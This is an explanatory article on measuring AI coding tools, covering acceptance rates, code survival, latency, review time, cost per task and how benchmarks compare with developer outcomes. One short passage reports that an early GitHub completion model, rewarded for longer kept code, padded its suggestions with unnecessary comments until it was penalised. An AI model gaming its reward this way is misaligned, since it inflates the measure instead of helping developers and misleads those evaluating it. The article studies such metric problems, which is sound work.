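Y has higher acceptance and retention rates than X, but it leaves 45 fewer characters in the code. Y could be X with a filter that hides the 60 least promising suggestions. Without the filter, the developer would have accepted 12 of those suggestions, totaling 150 characters, and kept 45 of those characters.

X isn't necessarily the better tool. To gain those 45 characters, the developer has to look at 60 more suggestions, which could easily take more time than she saves. But if one of the 12 had shown her a function she didn't know, it might have been worth more than all the others. Neither the acceptance rate nor the number of characters kept shows which tool is better, because neither includes the time it takes to read a suggestion or the value of a good one.

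### Raising the rate without helping anyone

A company that rewards its engineers for raising the acceptance rate can get a higher rate without a better model. The table shows what happens when tool X stays the same except for which suggestions appear or how the company counts them.

| Change to X | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Characters kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 30% | 360 |
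| Hide the 60 least promising suggestions | 40 | 18 | 45% | 315 |
| Split each suggestion in two, and show the second half only if she accepts the first | 130 | 60 | 46% | 360 |
| Add 50 suggestions of a closing bracket, of which she accepts 45 | 150 | 75 | 50% | 405 |
| Leave out 20 suggestions that vanished before she could read them | 80 | 30 | 37.5% | 360 |

Accepting a suggested bracket saves a programmer no keystrokes, because pressing Tab takes as many as typing the bracket. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues warned about splitting suggestions. GitHub originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but later found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions.

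In A/B tests at JetBrains, a filter that hid some suggestions raised the acceptance rate by 33 to 48%, depending on the programming language, while the share of code that came from autocomplete fell by 10 to 14%. The groups had at most 151 users each, and the fall wasn't statistically significant. A larger test, with about 3,500 users, evaluated a model that decides when to request a suggestion. The acceptance rate rose by 2.7% and the share of code from autocomplete fell by 2.4%, both statistically significant. Engineers can't predict such effects from old logs because users change their behavior. The model blocked about 20% of requests, but users created new opportunities for suggestions, so the number generated per user fell by only 13.8%.

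The acceptance rate can also fall when a tool becomes more useful. Meta sped up its model in one experiment, and more suggestions appeared before developers had typed past them. Developers saw 26% more suggestions and accepted 17% more, so the acceptance rate went down.

Hiding bad suggestions does help. Google added a check to filter out code that wouldn't compile. In the language Go, about 8% of suggestions had this fault, and the check caught 80% of those. The acceptance rate for single-line suggestions then rose to 1.9 times its earlier level in six weeks, compared with 1.3 times in languages without the check. If other languages resembled Go, removing the faulty suggestions could by itself have raised the rate by only about 7%. Tabachnyk and Nikolov presume that developers came to trust the tool more.

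Acceptance rate can sensibly be used to limit how much a tool interrupts people. In Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google*, engineers observe that developers increasingly review suggested code instead of writing it. The engineers typically use acceptance-rate targets to balance the effort of reviewing against its benefit.

### What Cursor and GitHub optimised

In 2025, Cursor trained its Tab model directly on whether users accepted its suggestions, using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. Jackson and colleagues explain the principle with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The expected reward is therefore highest if the model makes a suggestion only when p is above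 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Cursor needed user reactions to each new version of the model, so it released one and collected the results every 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so developers accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions. GitHub has published similar results for Copilot's next edit suggestions, which propose changes elsewhere in the code. The figures, from *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training*, compare each 2025 release with the version it replaced. The last column multiplies the other two changes and assumes the number of opportunities stayed the same.

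| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next edit suggestions, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Next edit suggestions, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | no change |
| Next edit suggestions, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |

The acceptance rate rose least with the April release, but that was the only release that clearly increased the number of accepted suggestions. Developers then complained that they were seeing too many suggestions, and GitHub showed fewer. The share of suggestions that developers hid fell by 20% in May and by a further 25.6% in November, so the later releases probably made the tool more pleasant to use.

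GitHub trained its custom model for ordinary completions to produce correct, relevant and helpful code, and used the behaviour of real users to decide whether to release it. It had broadened its goals from acceptance alone to include the number of characters users accepted and kept. The new model raised this number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Rewarding longer code can encourage padding. An early version of the model added unnecessary comments to its completions, and GitHub had to penalise them.

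### Why agents need other measures

A coding agent changes files directly, so there is usually no suggestion for the developer to accept. She may approve the agent's commands, but that isn't the same as approving its code. If she dislikes the result, she types another instruction, and the log contains no rejection. If every edit that went through counted as accepted, an agent that never asked permission would have an acceptance rate of 100%.

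*SWE-chat* instead measured how much of the agents' code reached a commit. The collection was first released in April 2026, and by September it held almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public projects whose developers had installed a logging tool. The researchers replayed each change to a file in order, marked the lines the agent had added and checked which were in the commit.

Of all the lines agents wrote, 59.4% survived. People deleted about 30%, and agents themselves replaced most of the other lines that didn't survive. Of the lines still present when the agent finished, 65.4% survived. In the April data, the figure for all lines was 44.3%. Agents may have improved since then, but the number of projects also more than tripled and the mix of agents changed.

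The true figure could be lower, because a developer who abandons everything an agent wrote leaves no log. It could also be higher, because code that someone moves or rewrites counts as lost. This second error seems small, since a manual check of 100 deletions found 92 in which the deleted code did not reappear in the commit in any form.

A high survival rate doesn't necessarily mean the code is good. The table compares sessions in which people and agents both wrote some of the committed code with "vibe coding" sessions, in which the agent wrote at least 99% of it.

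| | People and agent wrote code | Agent wrote nearly all |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Agent's lines that survived | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| New security flaws per 1,000 committed lines | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Median model cost per 100 committed lines | $0.92 | $2.71 |

More of the agent's code survived in the vibe coding sessions, but an automatic scanner found about three times as many new security flaws per line. The projects and tasks may have differed, so this doesn't prove that vibe coding caused the flaws, but the result fits the researchers' suggestion that more code may survive simply because people check it less.

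In the remaining 25% of sessions, people wrote all the committed code themselves, while the agent explained code, helped with debugging or ran commands. Understanding existing code was the most common specific purpose of a request, at 18.2%, ahead of creating new code at 12.1%. A measure based on surviving lines doesn't count any of this help.

User corrections capture some of the effort that line counts miss. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on 50.2% of prompts. The objections included correcting its approach, rejecting the work and reporting that it had failed. A language model sorted most of these objections, so the exact percentage is uncertain. Yet a language model also rated 87.5% of sessions across all the agents at least 50 out of 100 for success. Many users evidently got what they wanted after correcting the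 agent.

Corrections per prompt are a poor basis for comparing agents. Suppose two agents each need two corrections to fix the delivery bug. One developer uses 4 prompts, and the other uses 10 because she gives instructions in smaller steps. The correction rates are 50% and 20%, although both agents made the same number of mistakes. Corrections per finished task would be a fairer measure.

*SWE-chat* follows code only as far as the commit, and METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed their tests. A team that uses agents can also count merged pull requests, but it again has to choose a denominator. Suppose the team assigns 20 issues to an agent, the agent opens 12 pull requests, and reviewers merge 9. The merge rate is 75% of pull requests but 45% of issues. If the agent had attempted only the three easiest issues and reviewers had merged all three pull requests, the rate would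 be 100% of pull requests but 15% of issues.

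## Waiting time, checking time and cost

Acceptance and merge rates measure how much of an assistant's code developers keep, but not how long they spend getting it. That time includes writing requests, waiting for answers, checking them, and redoing the work when an answer is wrong. With autocomplete, each wait lasts a fraction of a second, and the main risk is that the suggestion arrives too late to use. An agent can take several minutes, so the time a developer loses depends partly on what they do while waiting.

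### Why a late suggestion is lost

Suppose the developer at the online shop stops typing in the middle of the delivery rule. The plugin waits 100 milliseconds to make sure she has paused, then takes another 50 to collect the nearby code and send it to a server. The model takes 120 milliseconds to write a suggestion, which takes another 40 to travel back and appear on her screen. The total latency is 310 milliseconds, and the model accounts for well under half of it. Someone who types 40 words a minute presses a key about every 300 milliseconds, so if the developer was only between two keystrokes, she would press the next key just before the suggestion appeared.

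In Meta's tool, typing another character or moving the cursor dismisses a suggestion. Dunay and colleagues found this a minor problem for single-line suggestions, but long ones could take more than two seconds to appear. They looked for ways to reduce the delay in the editor extension, in a helper program that runs alongside it, and in the service that runs the model.

The median (P50) describes a typical request, while the P95 is the delay that 5% of requests exceed. A service with a median of 100 milliseconds and a P95 of two seconds feels quick most of the time, but a developer who triggers 200 requests a day will wait more than two seconds for about ten of them. Slow cases matter more when one answer needs several model calls. Copilot's earlier system could make up to four calls in a row before it displayed an edit, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub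 Copilot*. If slow calls occur independently, the chance that at least one of four exceeds the P95 is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. For an agent that makes 20 calls, the chance is about 64%.

### What experiments show about speed

Most advice on how fast a tool should respond consists of rules of thumb. GoCodeo's *Real-Time Completion vs Delayed Suggestions*, a blog post from a company that sells coding tools, puts the limit for an "instant" response at 100 milliseconds and says developers will notice anything longer. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites an older guideline for software in general, which allows about one second before a delay interrupts the user's flow and ten seconds before attention wanders. Neither rule predicts how many more suggestions developers will accept if a tool gets faster.

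In a randomised trial of Copilot, Microsoft's engineers came closer to measuring the effect of delay. Their system speeds up the model by guessing how its answer will begin, so that the model can confirm several tokens at once instead of producing them one by one. Some users got an older, less accurate guess, and their suggestions took 11.4% longer to appear on average. They saw 8.4% fewer suggestions and accepted 7.9% fewer. Because both counts fell by similar proportions, the acceptance rate hardly changed, and a team that tracked only the rate would have missed the effect. The number of characters that users accepted and kept fell by only 2.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. The older guess also shortened the model's answers by 12.7%, so the delay may not be the only cause of these changes. Still, the result agrees with Meta's experience that developers accepted more suggestions from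 a faster model.

Faster suggestions aren't always better, though. Copilot waits 200 milliseconds before it displays a suggestion it has already stored, because one that appears too quickly can interrupt typing. When the engineers removed this delay for some users, they found no significant benefit and kept the delay, but the change in accepted suggestions could have been anything from a 17% fall to a 7% rise. In another experiment, they replaced two models with a single one. Its suggestions appeared 10.8% sooner but were evidently worse in some way that speed didn't make up for, since users kept 13.3% fewer characters after 30 seconds and dismissed 12.2% more suggestions.

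*Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) describes a two-month trial in which deliberately delaying suggestions raised the acceptance rate from 4.9% with no delay to 15.4% with a fixed delay and 18.6% with a delay that adapted to the developer. Only nine people took part, all volunteers from one laboratory. A longer delay also removes suggestions that a developer would have ignored while typing, which raises the acceptance rate even if she accepts no more suggestions.

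### The live test of Diff Diffusion

Most code models write one token at a time, so to change one word in a passage they may have to rewrite the whole passage. *Diff Diffusion* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the Chinese technology company ByteDance that edits existing code in a few steps. In each step, it marks many tokens at once to keep, delete or replace, and marks places to insert new ones. On passages of 140 tokens, it needed about 5 steps, while the company's previous model needed 126.

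ByteDance then randomly assigned users of its code editor to the old or the new model.

| Measure | Previous model | Diff Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 23.8% | 24.0% |
| Characters contributed per user input | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Accepted lines per user | 93.6 | 102.6 |
| Median model latency | 116 ms | 70.8 ms |

The median model latency fell by 39% and accepted lines per user rose by 9.6%, while the acceptance rate stayed about the same. The test can't establish that faster suggestions caused the increase in accepted lines, because the two groups also had different models and better suggestions could explain it too. In ByteDance's offline tests, the best version of Diff Diffusion made the right edit in 50.0% of cases, compared with 45.9% for the old model, and it was better at making no suggestion when no edit was needed.

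Chance could also explain these results, since Xu and colleagues report neither the number of users nor a margin of error. The number of characters contributed per user input didn't rise, so if the increase in lines is real, users must either have had more occasions for a suggestion or have accepted edits that changed fewer characters per line.

The 39% also covers only the model's share of the delay. In the example of the delivery rule, saving 45 milliseconds would cut the total delay by 15%, from 310 to 265 milliseconds. The only extra suggestions to arrive in time would be those for which the developer paused between 265 and 310 milliseconds. The direct saving in waiting time is tiny, at 45 seconds over 1,000 suggestions. Xu and colleagues don't report the P95 for the live test, so the slowest suggestions may have improved by more or less than the median. To isolate the effect of speed,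 ByteDance would have to give both groups the same model and delay the suggestions for one group.

### Checking takes longer than waiting

With early autocomplete, programmers spent far more time checking suggestions than waiting for them. Mozannar and colleagues recorded 21 programmers using the 2022 version of Copilot on set tasks, which took about 12 minutes on average. Immediately afterwards, each programmer watched the recording and labelled every segment with one of 12 activities, such as "writing new functionality" or "waiting for suggestion". Checking suggestions took the most time, at 22.4% of the session, compared with 14% for writing new code and 4.2% for waiting. All the activities that exist only because of Copilot, including writing prompts and editing suggestions, made up 51.5%.

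By these figures, removing the tool's delay would have saved at most 4.2% of the session, slightly less than cutting the time spent checking suggestions by a fifth would have.

Much of the checking happened after acceptance, when ordinary usage logs don't record it. Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion intending to read it later, for example because the editor colours accepted code, which makes it easier to read. They spent an average of 3.3 seconds checking these suggestions before accepting them, but 15.2 seconds when later checks were included. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had checked before accepting.

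The study had no comparison group without Copilot, so it doesn't show whether the checking took more or less time than writing the code would have. More than half of the participants had never used Copilot before, and practice might have made them quicker.

Newer studies of agents find that developers divide their time very differently. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, recorded ten experienced developers as they added features to an unfamiliar web application with a Copilot agent. They counted watching the agent work separately from reviewing its finished changes. The four developers who did well on both the tests and the interviews about their code spent 24.7% of the session watching the agent and 1.5% reading source code. One other developer watched for 38% of the session and passed only 31 of the 136 tests. Another watched for 11.7%, passed 112 tests and later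 admitted having "no understanding" of the solution. That developer saved time on checking, but whoever changes the code next will probably have to do some of the checking that was skipped.

Reviewing can also take some people longer than others. In *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025), programmers who use screen readers spent an average of 11.7 minutes reviewing an assistant's responses and 7.5 minutes prompting it.

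### What developers do while an agent runs

In the real sessions collected for *SWE-chat*, an agent worked for an average of 6.3 minutes after a request to write code and 3.5 minutes after a request to explain or test it. This elapsed time counts towards active human time only if the developer watches the agent or does nothing useful while waiting.

*One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of people building software by prompting, found that the tool was generating code for a quarter of the recorded time. While it did so, participants spent 61% of the time just waiting and 13% on productive work, though the productive share rose from 9% to 17% as they gained experience.

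Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. The interviewees found it hard to plan around a wait because they couldn't predict its length. One said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten of the 12 often watched the agent in case it made a mistake, and sometimes caught one, but mostly felt they were wasting time. Eleven switched to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. After switching, a person needs time to pick up the original task again, a delay called resumption lag. An agent makes this worse because it may stop to ask a question while the developer is away.

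Developers also start more agents while they wait. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people in Microsoft's research organisation who regularly ran several agents at once, usually three. They had to remember which window belonged to which task, divide the work to keep agents from editing the same code, and notice when an agent got stuck, which they sometimes missed.

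Long and colleagues then built a tool that helps plan the tasks and shows every agent's status on one screen. In a trial with 16 developers, participants completed 63% more short tasks per unit of time with the tool, but they didn't feel more in control of the agents or better able to redirect them. Developers could run agents in parallel with or without the tool, so the 63% gain reflects better supervision, not the benefit of running several agents instead of one.

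The developer's attention limits how many agents are worth running. If each task takes 15 minutes of prompting and checking and the agent runs for 6 minutes, two agents keep her busy, and a third would only leave finished work waiting. If the agent runs for 45 minutes, she can run up to four, since each needs her for 15 minutes in every hour. Resumption lag lowers this number. To measure active human time correctly, she has to divide each hour among the tasks she worked on. If she records the full hour for each of four tasks, she will count four hours of her time instead of one.

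### The expected time for a task

A simple formula combines these costs. Suppose the developer writes a request, waits, checks the result and, if it is wrong, does the whole task by hand. If p is the agent's success rate, then

expected time = prompting + waiting + checking + (1 − p) × manual time

The table applies it to two imaginary agents and a task that takes 30 minutes by hand.

| Minutes | Agent A (p = 0.6) | Agent B (p = 0.7) |
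|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 3 | 3 |
| Waiting | 1 | 6 |
| Checking | 8 | 12 |
| Expected manual work | 0.4 × 30 = 12 | 0.3 × 30 = 9 |
| Total | 24 | 30 |

Agent A saves 6 minutes and agent B saves none, even though B would rank higher on a benchmark. B's extra 10 percentage points of success save only 3 minutes on this task, while waiting for B and checking its work takes 9 minutes longer than with A. An agent saves time only if its success rate p is greater than the total time spent prompting, waiting and checking, divided by the time the task takes manually. That threshold is 0.4 for A and 0.7 for B.

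The inputs are invented but plausible. B's waiting time is close to the *SWE-chat* average. In *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation* (2025), participants took about 1.5 to 2.5 minutes to write a prompt.

If the developer can do other work while the agent runs, the waiting term shrinks. A's one-minute wait is too short for other work, so its total stays at 24.

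| What she does during B's 6 minutes | Minutes lost | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the agent | 6 | 30 |
| Does useful work for half the time | 3 | 27 |
| Does useful work throughout, then needs 2 minutes to pick up the thread | 2 | 26 |
| Does useful work throughout and resumes at once | 0 | 24 |

Even in the best case, B only matches A, because B takes 4 minutes longer to check. These totals include only active human time. The customer who reported the bug still waits an average of 30 minutes with B, whatever the developer does in the meantime.

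B's higher success rate is worth more on longer tasks. If the other terms stay the same and the developer watches the assistant work, B overtakes A on tasks that would take more than 90 minutes by hand. If she can spend all of the waiting time on other work, the threshold falls to 30 minutes. But longer tasks usually produce larger changes, which take longer to check, so the true thresholds are probably higher.

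The formula also assumes that success doesn't depend on task length. Suppose half the tasks take 10 minutes by hand and half take 50, so the average is still 30. If A succeeds on 90% of the short tasks and 30% of the long ones, its overall success rate is still 60%. But its failures leave an average of 18 minutes of manual work per task instead of 12, which eliminates the whole saving.

Another assumption is that a failed attempt is worthless. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work in many fields, uses nearly the same formula, without a term for prompting. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a model's draft. GPT-5 wrote its draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred it to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% from scratch, using the model makes the work 1.12 times as fast. *Counting the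 Bandages* (2026) notes that if those drafts needed no repair at all, the work would be 3.56 times as fast, so the true speedup could lie anywhere between the two. Even a model that answered instantly couldn't make this process more than about 3.7 times as fast, because the review alone takes 109 minutes.

The same reasoning gives a range of 12 to 24 minutes for agent A and 21 to 30 for agent B. The ranges overlap, so B could still be the better choice if its failures are much easier to repair than A's.

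Finally, the formula assumes that the developer catches every failure. Suppose she misses one in ten of A's failures, or 4% of all tasks, and each takes 120 minutes to find and fix later instead of 30 now. This adds 3.6 minutes to the average task, more than half the time A saves. Checking for 4 minutes instead of 8 would save time overall only if the share of tasks with a missed failure rose by less than about 4.4 percentage points (4 minutes divided by the extra 90 minutes each missed failure takes).

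### Cost per finished task

The total cost is the active human time multiplied by the developer's hourly cost, plus the price of the tool. Suppose the developer costs her employer 60 euros an hour, or 1 euro a minute, and a run costs 0.50 euros with agent A and 2 euros with agent B.

| Euros per finished task | By hand | Agent A | Agent B, she watches | Agent B, no waiting time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
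| Developer's time | 30.00 | 24.00 | 30.00 | 24.00 |
| Agent's run | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Total | 30.00 | 24.50 | 32.00 | 26.00 |

Every task in the table gets finished, because the developer completes the ones the agent fails. A different measure, the cost per solved task, is the price of a run divided by the success rate, or 0.83 euros for A and 2.86 euros for B. It suits automated work that no one has to read, but here it leaves out more than 90% of the cost.

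A team can calculate the cost per finished task over a month by adding the cost of everyone's time to the tool's price, then dividing by the number of tasks finished to the team's usual standard. The total should include failed runs and the time of colleagues who review the code. A fixed subscription costs less per task the more the team uses it. At 40 euros a month, it costs 0.50 euros per task for a developer who finishes 80 tasks and 4 euros for one who finishes 10.

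Whether a faster agent is worth a higher price depends on how the developer spends the wait. If B's maker offered to cut the run from 6 minutes to 2 for an extra 2 euros per task, a developer who watches the run would save 4 minutes, worth 4 euros. One who does other useful work during the run would save nothing, and her employer would still pay the extra 2 euros.

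## Whether higher-scoring models help programmers more

Agents A and B are imaginary, so they show only that a higher success rate needn't save time. To test real models, researchers have to give programmers several models with known benchmark scores and measure the results. Few have done so, because each extra model requires more participants, and the models are often out of date before the results appear. The two oldest studies, from 2022 and 2024, tested models that wrote a few lines or a single function at a time. Their figures are of little use for judging today's agents, but they show that test scores, programmers' opinions and working time can disagree.

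### Programmers' ratings of single solutions

In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) asked 49 professional programmers to rate solutions that five models had written for HumanEval problems. Each programmer reviewed 12 problems and, for each problem, saw the unit tests, one model's solution and the benchmark's reference solution. They rated on five-point scales whether the two solutions did the same thing, how useful the model's code would be as a starting point, and how much effort it would take to correct. The analysis covered 46 of the programmers and 290 solutions.

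Of the 77 solutions that passed the tests, the programmers found 75 at least somewhat useful. But they also found 90 of the 213 failed solutions (42%) at least somewhat useful. One failed solution, for counting even and odd digits, needed only a call to Python's absolute-value function to work.

Rated usefulness had a correlation of 0.62 with passing the tests and 0.48 with edit similarity. Dibia and colleagues combined the two measures by scoring every passing solution as 1 and every failing solution by its edit similarity. The combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with usefulness, so it accounted for about 49% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 38% for the tests alone.

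That improvement is probably larger than it would be on ordinary code. Tests and edit similarity disagreed on about 30% of HumanEval problems for the largest model, but the researchers chose a sample in which the two measures disagreed on two thirds. The sample therefore also contained unusually many near misses, which raises the share of failures that seem useful. The combined score is also flawed, because it would give the unchanged delivery bug, `if total > 50:`, 0.93 out of 1.

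The programmers could also see the correct answer, so they knew at once what was wrong with a failed solution. A developer at work has to notice the fault and then find it. The ratings therefore leave out much of this checking, which took up the most time in the 2022 recordings of Copilot users.

### Working time with seven models

Because programmers can find code useful without finishing any sooner, *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how long people took. Its 243 participants, 80% of them computer science students, had 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as they could in a web-based code editor. Some worked without AI, and the others had one of seven models, three as autocomplete and four as chat. The models received the task description only if the participant typed it in.

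Participants without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. The table shows how that time changed with each type of model (autocomplete and chat combined) and how much of the models' output participants used.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% |
| Code Llama 34B | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% |
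| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | −60 seconds | | |

Models with higher benchmark scores tended to save programmers more time, in both autocomplete and chat. However, only the time saved with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant, and no model significantly changed the number of tasks people finished.

The time savings weren't proportional to the scores, however. In chat, Code Llama 34B scored 19% higher on HumanEval than the 7B version, and people using it were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than Code Llama 34B, but people using it were only 8.3% faster. GPT-4o was not significantly better than GPT-3.5. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that benchmark gains may stop being useful in practice after a certain point.

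Their data is too limited to establish this. With about 25 to 35 people per model, the 95% interval runs from 2.8% to 38.7% for the first speed-up and from −11.2% to 24.6% for the second, so the two could easily be equal. The GPT-4o participants also joined later instead of being part of the random assignment, so they may have differed from the others.

The effect of AI help also depended on the kind of task. It reduced the time for data-handling tasks by 26.3% and for editing existing code by 17.1%, but people took 11.4% longer with it on algorithm puzzles, which came from HumanEval. A model's HumanEval score therefore reflected its skill at the kind of work where AI helped people least in this experiment.

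Participants' preferences did not reliably predict how fast they worked. They rated Code Llama 34B the least helpful model and accepted the fewest of its suggestions, yet they worked faster with it than with the 7B version. Some complained that its suggestions were irrelevant to their code. Its chat replies also took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models', and this delay evidently annoyed participants more than it slowed their work.

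Code survival matched the working times better. Accepted suggestions from Code Llama 34B and GPT-3.5 were more likely than the 7B model's to remain unchanged over the next minute. In GitHub's survey, retention per accepted suggestion had no correlation with how productive people felt. The two results are compatible because how fast people work can differ from how productive they feel.

### Votes inside a real editor

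Laboratory tasks leave out most of what developers do. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from developers doing their own work, through a free VS Code extension. When a developer pauses, the extension shows completions from two models, one above the other in random order. The developer presses Tab to accept the upper one, presses Shift+Tab to accept the lower one, or keeps typing to ignore both. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

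To turn the votes into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each contestant a strength, β. The probability that model i beats model j is

p = e^βi / (e^βi + e^βj)

and the fitting procedure looks for the strengths that best explain the votes. Two equally strong models each win half the time, and a model whose strength is 0.4 higher wins about 60% of the time. The method can therefore compare two models that rarely met, as long as both have played against others. By repeating the calculation on random resamples of the votes, the researchers obtained a margin of error for each strength.

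Speed could have distorted the votes, because developers might accept whichever completion appeared first. The extension therefore waited until both were ready. Each pair took as long as its slower completion, and the longer developers waited, the less likely they were to accept either one. Chi and colleagues then chose fast pairs more often, while still giving every pair some chance, which cut the median delay from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. That is still more than three times the delay in the earlier example of an ordinary autocomplete tool. The ranking also leaves out a model's speed, which a developer would notice when using that model on its own.

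The resulting ranking had almost no correlation with the rankings on three static benchmarks (rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.10). It was closer to the ranking in the coding section of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chat replies (0.62). Smaller models such as GPT-4o mini tended to do better on the benchmarks than with users.

One likely reason is the choice of tasks. Algorithm problems are common in benchmarks but made up only 18% of users' work. The researchers found that 31% of the head-to-head win rates changed substantially between votes on algorithm problems and votes on website and server code, compared with only 7% between Python and other languages.

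A correlation near zero for ten models is weak evidence that benchmarks are useless. With so few models, an observed value of 0.10 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Five of the ten were also about equally strong, so their order was partly luck. All ten were among the better models of their time, and adding some poor ones would probably have raised the correlation, because they would have ranked last both with users and on benchmarks.

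The votes also don't show which ranking was right. Each vote records that a programmer accepted a suggestion, and participants in *The RealHumanEval* accepted fewer suggestions from a model that made them faster.

### Ratings of a coding agent

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with agents in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* They ran A/B tests on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with about 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions. Each time the agent stopped, the user could rate its work from one to five stars. Users rated only about 5% of interactions, which left 1,747 rated sessions.

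To make use of the unrated sessions, the researchers trained a program to predict ratings from features such as the user's mood, the number of messages and whether the agent published its code at the end. Because predictions can be consistently too high or too low, they used the real ratings to correct them. Suppose the rated sessions average 4.0 stars, and the program predicts 4.1 for those sessions and 3.9 for the unrated ones. The unrated sessions appear to be 0.2 stars worse, so the corrected estimate is 3.8. If the program predicts badly, the method gives this adjustment less weight. On average, the margins of error were nearly 40% narrower than in a standard A/B test. The correction assumes that rated and unrated sessions are broadly alike. They were similar in most respects, but people who left ratings had sent more messages.

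Switching to a stronger model raised satisfaction by 6 to 8%, while changes to the harness, such as how the agent plans or remembers, changed it by less than 3%. This supports the expectation that better models satisfy users more. However, users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 on four of seven types of task, even though GPT-5 scored higher on six of seven coding benchmarks. This suggests that GPT-5's consistent lead on benchmarks didn't give users a consistently better agent, though four of seven is too close to an even split to show that Sonnet 4 is the better model.

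### How a strong correlation leaves room for mistakes

The closest agreement between test scores and a human-centred measure comes from *Beyond Pass@k*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. It describes a benchmark of 1,800 realistic coding tasks with review notes from 120 developers. Its composite score combines how readable the code is, how well it follows a developer's style and how easy it is to review. Across six model families, the correlation between pass@1 and the composite was 0.92, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest composite score of the unmodified models and not the highest pass@1.

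Such a strong correlation can hide many individual errors, because averaging removes them. Suppose solutions that pass their tests save a developer 10 minutes on average and those that fail save 4, with a standard deviation of 6 minutes around each average. If half the solutions pass, the correlation between passing and minutes saved is only about 0.45 for single solutions. If we instead average 400 solutions for each model and compare models whose pass rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the correlation rises to about 0.95, because most of the variation between individual solutions cancels out. The 0.62 from 2022 and the 0.92 from 2026 therefore needn't conflict, since the first is for single solutions and the second is for whole models. They also use different measures of usefulness.

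Comparing models with nearly equal scores is a separate problem. The table shows the chance that the higher-scoring of two models is the less useful one, assuming that benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and that usefulness is normally distributed around the trend.

| Difference in benchmark score | Correlation of 0.92 | Correlation of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 43% | 48% |
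| 7.5 points | 20% | 40% |
| 15 points | 5% | 30% |
| 30 points | less than 0.1% | 14% |

Even with a correlation of 0.92, choosing the higher-scoring model is little better than chance when it leads by 1.5 points. The choice is almost certain to be right when the lead is 30 points. The second column of percentages matters because six model families are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.92 with six data points runs from 0.43 to 0.99.

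*Beyond Pass@k* also shows that correctness and readability don't have to improve together. Further training on examples of preferred code raised the composite score by 16 points, while pass@1 fell by only 0.01. Reviewers read code optimised for the composite in 28% less time, and the share of its defects they found was 15 percentage points higher. A buyer who looked only at pass@1 would have missed these gains. The two scores probably rise together across models because a generally better model does better at both, but a maker can still improve one and neglect the other.

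### One task, two models

A more direct approach is to give people different models and measure how much sooner they reach the same result. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this kind, which randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active human time for the same task of speeding up a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model extra training).

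People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Comparing two models also avoids the need for a group without AI. Such a group has become hard to recruit because many developers don't want to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

Reaching a target 1.8 times as fast doesn't make the final result 1.8 times as good, because optimisation usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out. Suppose the Opus group cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 20 in the first 4.4 hours and to 18 by the end. After 4.4 hours, the Fable group's script would already have run in 18 minutes, only two minutes faster than the Opus group's at that point. The value of saving 3.6 hours of work depends on how much those two minutes matter.

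The task also suits AI unusually well because an agent can time the script after every change and discard ideas that don't make it faster, without asking anyone. A vague request for a new feature has no such measure. The limit was on people's active time, so the 1.8 figure doesn't include the price of the models or the hours they ran unattended.

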